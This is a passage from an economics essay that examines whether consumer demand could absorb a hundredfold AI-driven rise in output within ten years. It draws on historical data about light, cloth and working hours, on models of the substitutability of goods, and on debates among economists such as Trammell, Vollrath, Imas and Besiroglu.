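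That precedent is weaker than it first looks, because the number of consumers grew along with output. Of the six to seven doublings in output since 1820, population growth accounts for almost three and growth in output per person for almost four. Each person therefore had to find a use for only 14 times as much.

New consumers absorbed a large part of past growth in output, but they would absorb almost none in a ten-year boom. Output per person would have to rise more than 90-fold for total output to rise a hundredfold. That is over six times the proportional increase in output per person since 1820, and it would have to happen in a twentieth of the time.

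Besiroglu says in Hear This Idea's *Tamay Besiroglu on Explosive Growth from AI* that for most of history, extra output fed more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again. This loop broke when birth rates fell and growth began to make each person richer instead. He expects AI to restore it, with output paying for more computers and thus more artificial workers. That would restore the loop's effect on supply but not its effect on demand, because the old loop added consumers as well as workers.

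### Variety in modern statistics

Larger economies export more in total, and they also export more kinds of goods. In *The Variety and Quality of a Nation's Exports* (2005), David Hummels and Peter Klenow used data on shipments from 126 countries in about 5,000 categories of goods to break down the difference in total exports. Exporting in more categories accounted for about 60% of it, and more units in each category and higher prices accounted for the rest. This fits Besiroglu's remark to Patel that inventors need a market big enough to recover their costs.

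If the same split applied to a hundredfold increase, the range of goods would grow about 16-fold and the amount of each good about sixfold. The 16-fold figure happens to be close to the 18-fold widening at which, in the Forethought formula, the value of extra consumption falls no faster than under logarithmic utility. But the split comes from comparing large and small countries in a single year, when all 5,000 categories already existed. A small economy can grow by taking up products that larger ones already make, which the world as a whole cannot do.

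In *The Acceleration in Variety Growth* (2001), Mark Bils and Peter Klenow estimated that the variety of goods in the United States grew by roughly 1% a year between 1959 and 1999, and faster in the second half of the period. They reasoned that when new products make a category more attractive, people shift their spending towards it by more than incomes and prices can explain, and they based their estimate on the size of these shifts. Because the method attributes every unexplained shift to variety, it would also count a change in taste as growth in variety.

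In *Product Creation and Destruction* (2010), Christian Broda and David Weinstein studied barcode-level records of what American households bought in the 1990s and early 2000s. They found that products came and went about four times as fast as jobs do. When they accounted for the benefit of new products, the cost of living rose 0.8 percentage points a year more slowly than a price index with a fixed list of goods would suggest. That gain is worthwhile but small for so many new products, because most new barcodes are for another flavour or size of an existing product.

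An 18-fold widening of the range of goods in ten years requires growth of about a third a year, compared with these rates of around 1%. No rate in the historical record comes near that, but the record doesn't prove a limit, because no economy has ever put more than a few per cent of its workforce into inventing things.

Since 1820, the same inventions have often raised output and created the goods that people bought with their higher incomes. Electric motors, for example, made factories more productive and also went into refrigerators and washing machines. Production never ran far ahead of the range of goods, so the past cannot be used to test how people would respond if it did. That could happen if AI first takes over the work that people do now, because factories could then make far more of today's goods before anyone had designed new ones.

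Erdil and Besiroglu think invention is hard to separate from production. They told Patel that many discoveries come only from building things at scale. Nobody in 2005 had a sketch of the solar panel of 2025, and manufacturers developed it by making panels and improving them. This partly helps their case, because a much larger economy would give producers far more chances to learn. But it also means that designing a product is only the start. Erdil gives the example of the light bulb. Edison had to try one filament after another to find a material that would last, and then he had to build power stations and lay cables because American homes had no electricity. Sixty years later, about a fifth of American homes still had no electric light.

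## What happens to spending when a good becomes cheap

After electricity reached people's homes, light became so cheap that few people now think about its cost. People use thousands of times more light than they did in 1800 but spend a smaller share of their income on it. Consumption of a single good can therefore rise this much when its price collapses. But a good on which people spend little adds little to measured economic growth, however fast its output rises, because statisticians weight each good by its share of spending.

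### Light, cloth and soda

In *Do Real Output and Real Wage Measures Capture Reality?*, the economist William Nordhaus (1994) estimated the price of light back to Babylonian times. He priced the light itself, not the candles, oil or electricity that produced it. According to BBC News' *Why the falling cost of light matters*, he experimented with wood fires, oil lamps and light meters. A burning candle gives off about 13 lumens, the standard unit of light, so it needs about 77 hours to produce 1,000 lumen-hours. Paying for that much light took a person about five hours of work in 1800 and less than half a second by 1992.

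Better lamps explain much of this. According to Human Progress' *Lighting Costs Near Nothing Now*, a candle made from whale wax produced 0.1 lumens of light per watt, an electric bulb of 1883 produced 2.6, and a compact fluorescent bulb of 1992 produced 68.

Roger Fouquet and Peter Pearson estimated in 2006 that light in the United Kingdom cost less than one three-thousandth as much in 2000 as in 1800, after adjusting for inflation. Over the same period, income per person rose 15-fold and the use of light per person rose 6,500-fold.

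So people have already increased their consumption of light by far more than a hundredfold, though it took two centuries. This was possible partly because the way they produced light changed. A 60-watt bulb gives as much light as 66 candles, and nobody would want 66 candles burning in a bedroom. If candles had become 3,000 times cheaper and nothing had replaced them, people would surely have ended up using much less light than they do now.

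These figures imply that each person's spending on light only about doubled after inflation. Incomes rose 15-fold, so the share of income spent on light fell by at least 85%.

The share of income spent on light didn't fall steadily. Fouquet and Pearson later estimated that in the second half of the nineteenth century, a 1% fall in the price of light raised its use by as much as 1.7%, so people spent more on light as it got cheaper. This response weakened greatly in the twentieth century. Jeff Tsao and Paul Waide pooled data from six continents and three centuries and found that use rose by about 1% for each 1% fall in price or rise in income. That would keep light's share of income constant, but the figure is an average over three centuries, so the share could still have risen and then fallen.

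The economist James Bessen has described the same pattern for cotton cloth in the United States. In the nineteenth century, machines took over about 98% of the labour needed to weave a yard of cloth, yet the number of weavers grew because output rose more than 50-fold. Some of the extra cloth went to a growing population, but each person also bought much more. Many people had owned only one set of clothes, so when cloth became cheaper, their purchases rose proportionally more than the price fell. By the middle of the twentieth century, people already had plenty of clothes. Cloth continued to get cheaper, but people no longer bought enough extra to offset the fall in price, and the mills shed workers. Bessen found a similar rise and fall in employment in the steel and car industries.

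He explains the pattern by the range of uses people have for a good. At a very high price, only a few uses are worth paying for. A moderate fall in price makes many more uses worthwhile, so total spending rises. Once people are buying enough for nearly every use, a further fall mostly saves them money.

The saturating utility curve from the Forethought essay gives the same result. Suppose a buyer would pay $1 a unit for the first small amount of a good, and the value of each additional unit falls as that curve implies.

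| Price per unit | Units bought | Total spending |
|---|---|---|
| $1.00 | 0 | $0 |
| $0.90 | 0.1 | $0.09 |
| $0.37 | 1.0 | $0.37 |
| $0.10 | 2.3 | $0.23 |
| $0.01 | 4.6 | $0.05 |
| $0.001 | 6.9 | $0.007 |

Spending peaks at a price of 37 cents. When the price then falls about 370-fold, to a tenth of a cent, purchases rise only sevenfold. People's use of light grew far more than this, because their incomes were rising and they kept finding new uses for it.

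The original Coca-Cola's share of American soda sales followed a similar course for a different reason. The drink went on sale in 1886, so its share must have risen from zero before it fell from over 50% to under 20%. Oversupply did not cause the fall, since the company could always limit its output to the most profitable quantity, as the Forethought essay points out.

Trammell asks in that essay what would have happened if 7Up had been the only other soda. As factories made more and more 7Up, people would have tired of it and paid more for a Coke, so Coke's share would eventually have risen. Its share didn't rise because rival companies introduced many new drinks.

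New uses can also make a good's share of the economy grow again. Oil was mainly a lamp fuel until engineers used it to power cars and jets and chemists made it into plastics. Its share then rose even as production grew a thousandfold. Trammell suggests that growth in the richest countries may have stayed so steady partly because one good after another has risen and then fallen in share. People move their spending to newer goods before the older ones are practically free.

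### How fast growth could "eat itself"

Real GDP is the usual measure of an economy's output, adjusted for inflation. To find how fast it grows, statisticians multiply each good's growth by its share of spending and add up the results. Suppose people spend half their money on good A, whose output grows 50% a year, and half on good B, whose output grows 10%. Real GDP then grows 30%. If A becomes so cheap that its share of spending falls to a tenth, real GDP grows only 14%, even though the output of both goods is growing as fast as before.

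Vollrath objected in his review of Davidson's report that explosive growth might "eat itself", because AI will not raise productivity equally fast for every product. People want some of everything, so when one product becomes very cheap, they spend the savings on others. Growth in the whole economy then falls towards the growth rate of the slowest-growing product. The faster the leading products improve, the sooner this happens.

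Vollrath allowed that growth could stay high if AI improved every product quickly, so that even the slowest grew by something like 20% a year. He doubted this would happen, since he could not see how AI would improve a massage or an exercise class, and he did not want dinner out with his wife to be faster or more efficient. He also allowed that AI might invent a new kind of product that attracted a lot of spending, which would keep growth high for a while.

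As farming became more productive, its share of American workers fell from about 40% in 1900 to less than 2% today, even though farms now produce far more food. If food took 5% of all spending, doubling its output in a year would add only about five percentage points to that year's growth.

Vollrath's objection is about measured growth and doesn't require anyone to turn down the extra output. People in his example take all of good A they want and are better off for it. But Erdil and Besiroglu define explosive growth by the figure a statistical agency would report, so the objection applies directly to their forecast.

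### Putting numbers on the slow goods

Patel attributed his version of this objection to the economist Tyler Cowen. Erdil asked for numbers on the slow goods and replied that if they were a small part of the economy, automating everything else would still produce a lot of growth. He added that workers displaced by automation could move into the slow sector and increase its output.

A simple calculation shows how much depends on the numbers. Suppose that slow goods take 10% of spending at the start and that their output never changes, while the output of everything else rises 1,000-fold. Over ten years, that would mean doubling every year. Using the standard formula that Erdil and Besiroglu apply to such cases, total output rises by a factor of

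(0.9 × 1000^ρ + 0.1)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

and σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily buyers replace one good with another as relative prices change. When σ is 0.5, ρ is −1 and the formula becomes 1 ÷ (0.9/1000 + 0.1), which is 9.9.

| Elasticity of substitution | Increase in total output | Slow goods' final share of spending | Most that output could rise, however fast the other goods grow |
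|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9.9x | 99% | 10x |
| 0.7 | 88x | 68% | 215x |
| 0.8 | 219x | 38% | 10,000x |
| 1.0 | 501x | 10% | no limit |

At an elasticity of 0.5, measured output cannot rise a hundredfold, even if nine-tenths of today's economy becomes free. At 0.7, it rises a hundredfold once the fast goods have grown about 1,500-fold, and at 0.8, once they have grown about 300-fold.

The table leaves out Erdil's point about workers changing jobs. If workers are initially spread across the economy in proportion to spending, a tenth of them produce the slow goods. Moving everyone else into that work could raise its output tenfold. Total output would then rise 92-fold at an elasticity of 0.5, 325-fold at 0.7 and 457-fold at 0.8. This greatly improves the worst case, but it assumes that every displaced worker can do the new work and that customers want ten times as much of its output.

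Erdil and Besiroglu expect the slow goods to be those that people value only when other people provide them. They guess that these goods make up 5–10% of the economy and that the elasticity is about 0.7. They calculate that output could rise 1,000-fold to 10,000-fold if everything else were unlimited and workers moved into the slow sector. They think output has probably grown about as much since the Industrial Revolution, although the Maddison figures show only about a hundredfold increase since 1820.

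If the fast goods grow 1,000-fold and nobody changes jobs, output would rise between 88-fold and 220-fold under the preferred values. That is close to the figure in Patel's question, but a small change in the assumptions could alter it considerably. If the slow goods started at 25% of spending, for example, output would rise only 18-fold.

### How readily do buyers switch?

Erdil and Besiroglu call an elasticity of 0.7 realistic but don't derive it from data. Nordhaus looked for evidence of easy substitution in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021). He reasoned that rapid progress in computing could make the whole economy take off only if people readily replaced other things with information technology as it became cheaper. In that case, fast-improving goods would take a growing share of spending, productivity growth would speed up, and the owners of capital would receive a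 growing share of income.

Nordhaus tested for these and other signs in American data, found that most were absent, and concluded that a takeoff was not near. The share of income going to capital had risen, but so slowly that a takeoff would still be many decades away. His data predate the current generation of AI, so they are better evidence about how buyers respond to cheap goods than about what AI can produce.

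Estimates of the elasticity vary a lot. In 2013, Berthold Herrendorf, Richard Rogerson and Ákos Valentinyi estimated it for the United States in two ways. They got about 0.85 when they classified spending by the final products people buy, and close to zero when they divided each purchase into the work of farms, factories and service businesses. A restaurant meal, for example, is one purchase in the first method but a bundle of farming, processing and serving in the second. People will switch between meals at home and meals out, but both require food.

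Diego Comin, Danial Lashkari and Martí Mestieri also found an elasticity well below 1 in a 2021 study of how economies shift from farming to manufacturing and then to services. But they attributed more than 75% of the shift to people wanting different things as they grew richer, and only the remainder to prices.

That result exposes a weakness in the two-sector calculation. The formula assumes homothetic preferences, meaning that richer and poorer populations facing the same prices divide their budgets in the same proportions. If the slow goods are luxuries, rising incomes will also increase their share of spending, and output will grow less than the table shows. The formula also assumes a constant elasticity, but buyers responded strongly to cheaper light and cloth at first and weakly later. No one has observed how buyers respond when most goods become hundreds of times cheaper within a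 decade.

### Will people want goods made by people?

Human-made goods are the most likely slow goods because machines cannot increase the number of people. Robots might eventually grow food, build houses and perform surgery, but they cannot replace a human singer for an audience that wants to hear a human.

In *What will be scarce?*, Imas argues that spending in rich countries will shift towards such goods as AI makes everything else cheap. He calls this part of the economy the relational sector, which includes teaching, nursing, childcare, therapy and hospitality as well as art and craft. His first example is Starbucks, which tried to cut costs with more automation and fewer workers, then decided this was a mistake and began hiring more baristas for each shop. Customers stayed longer when there were comfortable seats and handwritten notes on their cups.

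*The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2023), a reply to Erdil and Besiroglu, makes a similar point with baristas. Machines can already pour coffee, yet baristas in Washington earned about $17 an hour, compared with an average wage of $2 to $3 in India. The Washington baristas could earn this much because people around them had become productive enough in other jobs to afford human service.

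Imas thinks the desire for human-made goods is hard to satisfy because it partly depends on what other people have. In his experiments with Kristóf Madarász, people would pay roughly twice as much for a product when they learned that some others, picked at random, could not get it. The participants were anonymous, so they were not trying to impress anyone. In later work with Graelin Mandel, people bid for art prints. Being the only copy raised the value of a human-made print by 44%, but that of an AI-generated print by only 21%. People seemed to regard anything made with AI as easy to copy.

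The experiments support Imas's claim about where people will spend their money, but that spending would make a hundredfold increase in measured output harder to reach. A person who pays double for an exclusive print still has only one print. If many people shift their spending to such goods, prices rise but quantities do not, as with lakeside plots.

Household spending also fits his account. In a 2022 American survey, the richest fifth of households spent about 4.3 times as much as the poorest fifth overall, but the gap was much larger for restaurant meals, entertainment and education. The relational sectors employ nearly 50 million Americans, far more than Erdil and Besiroglu's 5–10% would imply, but many of those workers have jobs only because no machine can yet do them. A patient, for example, may not care whether a person or a machine gives an injection. Surveys of current spending can't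 measure the relevant share, which is what people would still pay humans to do when a machine could do it just as well.

### The case against human-made goods taking over

Even a mild preference for human-made goods could let them take most of the spending. The Forethought essay illustrates this with the formula

u = 10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

where K is the quantity of machine-made goods per person and L is the quantity of human-made goods. Machine-made goods can provide up to ten units of utility, while human-made goods can provide only one. With one unit of each, people spend 9% of their money on human-made goods. If machines raise K to five while L stays at one, the share rises to 52%. At ten, it is 99%. People still care less about human-made goods overall, but they have so many machine-made ones that another is worth almost nothing.

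Trammell nevertheless expects human-made goods to stay a small part of the economy in the long run, because K is really many goods. If inventors keep adding new kinds of machine-made goods, people need not tire of them, and human-made goods lose share just as Coca-Cola did. He points out that arts, entertainment and recreation together make up only 1.1% of American GDP, and wages in the sector less than 0.6%.

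Imas relies partly on work by the economist Joachim Hubmer, who studied 362 kinds of goods in the United States. Hubmer found that richer households spend a larger share of their money on goods that take a lot of labour to make, as Imas expects. But as the whole country grew richer, the share of income going to workers fell, because new technology expanded the use of machines faster than rising incomes increased the demand for labour.

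Limited time could also reduce demand for human-made goods, since an evening spent at a concert can't be spent on something else. Trammell gives the example of driverless taxis. Some riders already prefer them to cars with human drivers, and would not take the human-driven car even if it were free. If machine-made entertainment becomes good enough, people might decline to watch human performers for the same reason.

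Trammell and Imas debated this in the comments on Imas's essay. Imas had suggested looking at what billionaires buy today, including handmade clothes and meals that other people prepare for them. Trammell replied that the rich have probably spent more than the poor on such things since the Dark Ages. He added that people are now hundreds of times richer than they were then, yet still spend almost nothing on human performers. As in his Mongolian example, people spent the money on new kinds of goods instead, so a medieval lord's budget would have been a poor guide to what an American on $40,000 a year buys today.

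Imas argued in the essay that he and Trammell were answering different questions. Trammell asks what happens in the very long run, after machines have created many new kinds of goods, while Imas asks where spending will go as existing goods become cheap. Imas also thinks artisans lost out to factories because most households were too poor to pay extra for handmade things, which may not be true of households in the future.

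Patel's ten-year period is closer to the one Imas has in mind. Trammell's argument depends on new goods arriving about as fast as old ones become abundant. If factories multiply today's goods before inventors can develop new ones, people will have more reason to spend on each other's services, and measured growth will slow at least until the new ones arrive.

### Better off, but growing more slowly

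New kinds of goods do not guarantee fast measured growth either. In Trammell's example of food and string quartets, measured growth slows only because someone invents quartets, and nobody has less food as a result. Banning quartets would return measured growth to food's 5% a year but make everyone worse off.

Suppose, in the same example, that people enjoy quartets for some years and then lose them. They end up with the same amount of food and music as if quartets had never existed. But real GDP ends up lower than it would have been, because growth was slower in the years with quartets and the loss of the music counts as a further fall. Two economies producing identical goods can therefore have different real GDP because their histories differ.

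This can happen even when machines do all the work. In an example from Trammell, people start with one unit of an old good. Then full automation arrives, a new good appears, and productivity in making both grows 30% a year. People put all the extra capacity into the new good. After 14 years, they have 66 units of it for each unit of the old one, and total output has risen 67-fold. From then on, output of the old good grows 100% a year, but output of the new good stops growing. Since the old good takes only 1/67 of spending, the economy grows 1.5% a year.

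At that rate, measured output would take another 27 years to reach a hundred times its starting level. By then, people would have more than a hundred million times as much of the old good as they started with. If nobody had invented the new good, measured growth would have been far faster, but people would have been much worse off.

Jess Riedel objected in the comments that neither automation nor invention was essential to the example. Growth would slow in the same way if the new good had always been available but people began to want it only once they had enough of the old one. He is right about the mathematics, but invention still matters in practice. Even if AI removed every bottleneck in making today's goods, inventors could keep creating goods that are slow to produce, at least at first.

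There are two reasons to expect output of new goods to grow slowly. First, the more goods there are, the fewer researchers can work on improving each one. Trammell illustrates this with an economy in which researchers could raise the output of a single good by 5% a year. If they split their efforts among ten goods, output of each good grows only 0.5% a year, and so does measured output. Second, producers learn by making things, and they have had less practice with new products than with old ones. But output of some recent inventions, such as computer chips, has grown much faster than output of old goods like live music.

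### What real GDP leaves out

Some of the gap between measured growth and actual improvement comes from mistakes that statisticians could correct. Nordhaus found that traditional price indexes had overstated the rise in the price of light by a factor of 900 to 1,600 since the start of the nineteenth century. These indexes follow the price of candles and then of electricity, but miss most of the improvement in how much light each dollar buys. If the indexes for other goods had similar errors, the world economy would already have grown by much more than a hundredfold since 1820.

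Free products, such as search engines, seem to cause a smaller error. Erdil and Besiroglu cite an estimate that counting free online content would have added 0.03 percentage points a year to American growth between 1995 and 2014. Economists can also ask people how much they would accept to give up a free product and add that value to output.

Better data would not solve the problem with the string quartets. Trammell shows that real GDP growth tracks how well off people are when everyone has the same homothetic preferences, but it may not when people have different tastes or divide their budgets differently as they grow richer. Richer countries are still usually better places to live than poorer ones, because both have access to much the same range of goods. But if two possible futures have different inventions, the one with faster growth isn't necessarily better.

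Oberfield (2023), in *Inequality and Measured Growth*, presents a model in which a more equal economy has permanently higher measured growth than a less equal one, but living standards in both improve at the same rate in the long run. Every good starts as a luxury and ends as a necessity, and producers get better at making whatever sells most. When incomes are more equal, people buy more of the same things, so productivity in making those goods rises faster, which raises measured growth. But people later move on to other goods, and the savings on the old ones matter less and less.

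*Non-Exponential Growth Theory* (Horii, 2023) models an economy in which the same number of new goods arrives each year, each good becomes cheaper as it ages, and people gradually stop spending money on the oldest ones. Measured output grows at a steady percentage rate indefinitely, even though neither the range of goods nor the quantity or quality of any one good does. In this model, measured output could eventually rise a hundredfold while the range of goods widened much less. Horii finds that the official figure would tend to understate the benefit, because it captures only part of what people gain when a new good first appears.

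The range of goods could therefore widen enough to keep people from tiring of them without measured output rising a hundredfold. Trammell thinks there is about a one-in-three chance that something in fixed supply will permanently keep measured growth from exceeding ten times its current rate, or about 30% a year. His candidates include natural beaches, historical artefacts, cleared flight paths for private jets and the human touch. Including the chance that growth stays slow for other reasons, he puts the odds that it never exceeds that rate at about even. Patel's hundredfold increase in a decade would require growth of 58% a year.

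## Can people take up so much in ten years?

Many objections to growth of 58% a year concern how much people could ever consume, rather than how fast consumption could rise. Erdil told Patel that this was "fundamentally the wrong kind of objection". Income per person in the most advanced economies has grown about 2% a year since 1900, according to Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth*. At that rate, income per person would rise a hundredfold in 233 years. Few economists call that impossible, so Erdil suspects special pleading when they object to reaching the same level sooner.

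The charge does not apply to Vollrath. He expects productivity to stop growing at some level, perhaps 100 or 1,000 times today's, however long the economy takes to reach it. His view is consistent, but it gives no reason to think a hundredfold increase is impossible.

Someone who accepts a hundredfold increase by about 2260 can still doubt that it could happen by the late 2030s. Over 233 years, about eight generations would grow up, each taking for granted things that its parents had to get used to. In ten years, the same people would have to make all the adjustments, with each year bringing as much growth as 23 years do now.

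The economist Matt Clancy makes a similar comparison in *The Great Inflection?*, a debate with Besiroglu about much slower growth. They define explosive growth as growth at ten times the usual rate for at least a decade. Clancy calculates that ten years of 20% growth would bring about 90 years' worth of ordinary progress, enough to go from covered wagons to rocket ships.

Most of the increase would also come late. At 58% a year, output is ten times its starting level after five years and 63 times after nine. In the tenth year alone, it rises by 37 times its starting level. People would have only 18 months to get used to the last doubling, compared with five years for the first tenfold increase.

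### Twenty-four hours in a day

It takes time to consume most things, and nobody can buy a longer day. The economist Gary Becker built this into consumer theory in 1965 by counting the consumer's time as part of the price:

full cost = money price + hours needed × value of an hour

Suppose a two-hour film costs $15 and the viewer values an hour at $30, so the full cost, including time, is $75. If the ticket becomes free, the full cost falls only to $60. If the viewer then gets richer and finds better ways to spend an evening, so that an hour is worth $300, the full cost of watching the free film rises to $600. Trammell writes in the Forethought essay that he would pay not to watch most films, even most of those he would somewhat enjoy.

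In *The Harried Leisure Class* (1970), the Swedish economist Staffan Linder argued that growth makes people feel rushed because they own more things but have no more time to use them. They therefore use each one less, or use several at once. His example was a man who drinks coffee and cognac, smokes a cigar, reads a newspaper, listens to Bach and entertains his wife, all at the same time.

The 24-hour limit applies to the level of consumption, since people in 2260 will have no more hours in a day than people in 2036, though they will have had longer to invent ways around it. Extra spending can make each hour better or more expensive, or buy things that need no attention, such as a stronger roof. It could also buy more waking time. The Forethought essay suggests medical treatments that let people sleep less, and others that raise metabolism or stamina, since appetite and energy also limit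 consumption.

People with higher pay have not changed how they spend their free time very much. The table gives 2025 figures for American full-time employees from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *American Time Use Survey* (2026).

| Leisure, hours per day | Lowest-paid quarter (up to $840 a week) | Highest-paid quarter ($2,021 a week or more) |
|---|---|---|
| Watching TV | 1.97 | 1.78 |
| Games and computer use | 0.65 | 0.37 |
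| Socialising | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Relaxing and thinking | 0.35 | 0.16 |
| Sport and exercise | 0.21 | 0.36 |
| Reading | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| Other, including travel | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Total | 4.20 | 3.71 |

Employees in the highest-paid quarter all earn at least 2.4 times as much as anyone in the lowest-paid quarter, but on average they have about half an hour less leisure a day. Both groups spend just under half of their leisure watching television, which costs very little per hour. The higher-paid employees must therefore spend most of their extra money on other things, or on making the same hours more comfortable.

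The top group starts at about $105,000 a year, so it doesn't show what millionaires do. *Time Use and Happiness of Millionaires* (Smeets, Whillans and colleagues) compared 863 wealthy people in the Netherlands with 1,232 members of the general population and found that both groups worked about the same amount. According to Pulse Kenya, both also spent about 46% of their time on leisure. But the millionaires spent 22% of their time on active leisure, such as exercise, hobbies, prayer and volunteering, while other people spent 15.7%.

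Money seems to have changed what these people did with their free time more than how much of it they had. But prayer and volunteering use few goods, and exercise doesn't have to use many. If other people made the same change when they became rich, they might spend only a little more on leisure.

### A hundred times more per hour

The average adult in the world has an income of about $30,000 a year, and the average American has 5.2 hours of leisure a day. Someone with both who spent everything they earned would spend about $16 per hour of leisure, including rent and groceries. If their income rose a hundredfold, they would spend about $1,600 per hour of leisure, or $8,200 a day.

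Machines could free up more time for leisure. Americans aged 15 and over average 3.0 hours a day on paid work and 2.0 on household activities such as cooking and cleaning. If machines took over all of this, leisure would roughly double, to 10.2 hours a day. Spending per hour of leisure would still have to rise about 51-fold, to roughly $810.

People could spend that much on better entertainment. A two-hour film at $810 an hour would bring in $1,620 from each viewer, so a $100 million production could break even with about 62,000 viewers. Film-makers could produce a blockbuster for every medium-sized town, or for every 62,000 people worldwide who share an unusual taste. Viewers would probably get films that suit them better than today's. It is much less clear that they would value the improvement enough to pay $1,620, when they could watch another town's blockbuster for almost nothing.

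Goods that need little attention avoid the limit set by people's time. A house shelters its owner all night, and a medical treatment may take an hour and improve every hour for years. Computers could also work for people while they do other things, for example by checking their health records for early signs of disease. A hundredfold increase in consumption would therefore depend heavily on such goods, unless people came to value very expensive ways of spending their time.

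### Taking the gains as free time

People could also respond to higher productivity by working less. Keynes expected a fifteen-hour week by about 2030. He thought most people would still need some work to be contented, but in the passage reproduced by For Work / Against Work, he judged that three hours a day would be "quite enough".

Keynes's forecast was reasonable at the time. The usual working week for a full-time American had fallen from 69 hours in 1830 to 47 in 1930, while living standards rose. He was also about right on income. Growth of 2% a year since 1930 would have raised income 6.7-fold by now, within his range of four to eight times.

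But working hours have not fallen nearly as far as he expected. A fifteen-hour week would be 780 hours a year, even with no weeks off. American workers averaged 1,799 hours in 2023 and Germans 1,343, according to Databoks' *Mexico, an OECD Country with the Longest Working Hours*. OECD figures in *Average annual hours actually worked per person in employment* (2026), published by the Japanese labour institute JILPT, show that annual hours fell 16% in Germany between 1985 and 2016, but only 3% in the United States.

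Project Syndicate's *Labor’s Paradise Lost* blames inequality, because well-off people took most of the productivity gains after hours stopped falling in the 1980s. That may explain why people on low pay still work long hours, but not why the well-paid Americans in the time-use survey have less leisure than everyone else.

Cowen (2026), in *Human Life in a Post-AGI World*, points out that people took much of their extra leisure as retirement, which has grown longer and healthier. Weekly hours therefore understate how much free time people gained over their lives. He expects AI to strengthen this pattern, with people working harder at first, because those who learn to use AI early will gain an advantage, and receiving the "leisure dividend" later. If he is right, people might have less time to enjoy new goods during the boom than they have now.

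Higher wages let people afford more time off, but they also raise the earnings people lose by taking it. For someone who lives on wages and has logarithmic utility (θ = 1), the two effects cancel out and hours stay the same. If θ is 2 and every hour of work is equally unpleasant, a hundredfold rise in the hourly wage cuts hours to a tenth, so total earnings rise only tenfold.

History falls between these cases. Workers in wealthy countries now work about half as many hours a year as in the late nineteenth century, according to Human Progress' *Working hours in wealthy countries declined by half over last 150 years*. At 2% annual growth, income per person rises about 13-fold in 130 years. With hours halved and the same share of people employed, output per hour would have risen about 26-fold.

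If hours kept responding to productivity in the same way, a hundredfold rise in output per hour would cut the American working year to about 680 hours, or 13 hours a week. Output would then rise 38-fold. On this rough calculation, Keynes's 15-hour week would arrive after several more doublings of productivity. But American hours have barely fallen since 1985, so the old relationship may no longer hold.

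### Retiring at 35

Vollrath thought people would cut their hours much further if productivity grew explosively. Suppose it grows 30% a year and only a third of this growth reaches wages. Wages still double about every seven years, so someone who starts work at 21 has four times their original living standard by 35, even without promotions or returns on savings. Vollrath saw no reason this person could not retire. Someone who found retirement boring could work 15 hours a week, or work one year and go backpacking in Tibet the next.

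He concluded that output might not rise at all, because people would reduce their labour and the capital they provide as fast as productivity rose. He thought this would be a great outcome, though it would not be explosive growth in output.

For output to stay constant for long, however, people would have to make extreme choices. To cancel out productivity growth of 30% a year, they would have to cut the labour and capital they supply by 23% every year. After a decade, someone who started with a 35-hour week would be working two and a half hours a week and consuming no more than at the start. In the past, people took some of their gains as free time but most as consumption.

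Davidson replied that if AI automated the production of goods as well as research, people could work less without reducing output. Robots would replace human workers, and output would depend only on technology and the amount of capital. Vollrath accepted that this would probably be right eventually. But he thought people might then choose to have less capital, asking, "How many robot servants can one family use?" Davidson took him to mean that people might prefer slower growth even if they could have 30% a year without working, and Vollrath agreed.

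If robots do the work, people can have more output without giving up free time, so those who love leisure have no reason to refuse it. Building more robots uses resources that could produce something to consume today, but that is a small sacrifice for people who already have nearly everything they want. Vollrath's last reply therefore depends on whether people run out of uses for what robots can make, rather than on how much they value leisure. Extra free time might even help people consume more, since people with jobs have few hours in which to use what they buy.

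### How fast do people adopt new products?

Major new products have usually taken decades to reach most households. Cowen says the United States needed 40 years to distribute electricity well. Cars took about three decades to go from being rare to almost one per American household, and refrigerators took as long to go from under half of homes to nearly all.

Some of these delays came from slow supply rather than reluctant customers. Families could not use a refrigerator until a power line reached them, and many could not afford a car until manufacturers learned to make cheap ones. A rapid rise in both incomes and production would remove some of these obstacles. Past adoption times are therefore better evidence of how long an ordinary economy takes to supply a new product than of how long people take to want it.

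AI chatbots have spread much faster. Besiroglu cited ChatGPT when Patel asked whether new products would need time to find their uses. OpenAI released it in November 2022, and four years later more than a billion people use AI. Patel pointed out that ChatGPT was a purely digital service. Its users already had a phone or computer and an internet connection, so they could try it without waiting for anyone to build or deliver anything.

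ChatGPT shows that hundreds of millions of people can get used to something quite unfamiliar in a few years. But a person can adopt a chatbot, especially a free one, without consuming much more output. Adopting a new kind of house or transport would cost them more.

Companies may also adopt AI quickly. Erdil said a new employee in a particularly difficult job might take six months to become productive, and he thought AI systems that could replace whole workers might fit in about as easily. That would speed up production, but how quickly consumers could find uses for the output is a separate question.

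China is a better example of a whole population changing how it lives. Erdil told Patel that China in the late 1990s and 2000s gives some idea of how transformative explosive growth would be, though China grew more slowly. At 10% a year, output rises 2.6-fold in ten years, 17-fold in thirty and a hundredfold in 48. A Chinese worker could therefore see much more change in one career than most Europeans have, but still much less than Patel described.

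China also had advantages over a world in which everyone gets richer at once. Foreign companies had already designed most of the cars, appliances and phones that Chinese families began to buy, and those families could see how households in richer countries used them. Much of the growth also went into investment, so families did not have to find uses for everything the economy added. Erdil noted the massive accumulation of capital, and by the 2000s households consumed well under half of China's output.

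The rest of the world could follow China's example for the first part of a boom. Raising everyone to the average consumption of today's top 10% would take a 4.3-fold increase and few new inventions. At 58% a year, output would grow that much in just over three years. Builders might struggle to put up enough houses in that time, but people would have no trouble using them.

After that, people would have to learn about many new things. The surveys that Chai and colleagues used divide British household spending into a little over 200 kinds of goods. If the range widened 18-fold in ten years, there would be about 3,400 additional kinds, or almost one a day. Nobody would need to buy them all, and an AI assistant could do much of the searching. But people would still have to try many of them to find out which they liked, and that would take up some of the limited time they have for enjoying them.

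### Can inventors keep up?

In his debate with Besiroglu, Clancy expects many small obstacles to slow AI down. Some are natural, such as the time it takes for crops to grow, or for a disease to progress while researchers test a treatment. Others are legal, such as clinical trials for drugs, planning permission for buildings and safety clearance for autonomous aircraft. He thinks no single obstacle would be enough to prevent explosive growth, but together they could.

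Besiroglu replied that researchers could run many tests at once. If a company normally launches one rocket, learns from the explosion and launches an improved design a year later, it could instead launch tens or hundreds of designs at about the same time. This would waste a lot of rockets, but a much richer economy could afford them. He also expected AI to design more informative experiments and replace some physical tests with simulations.

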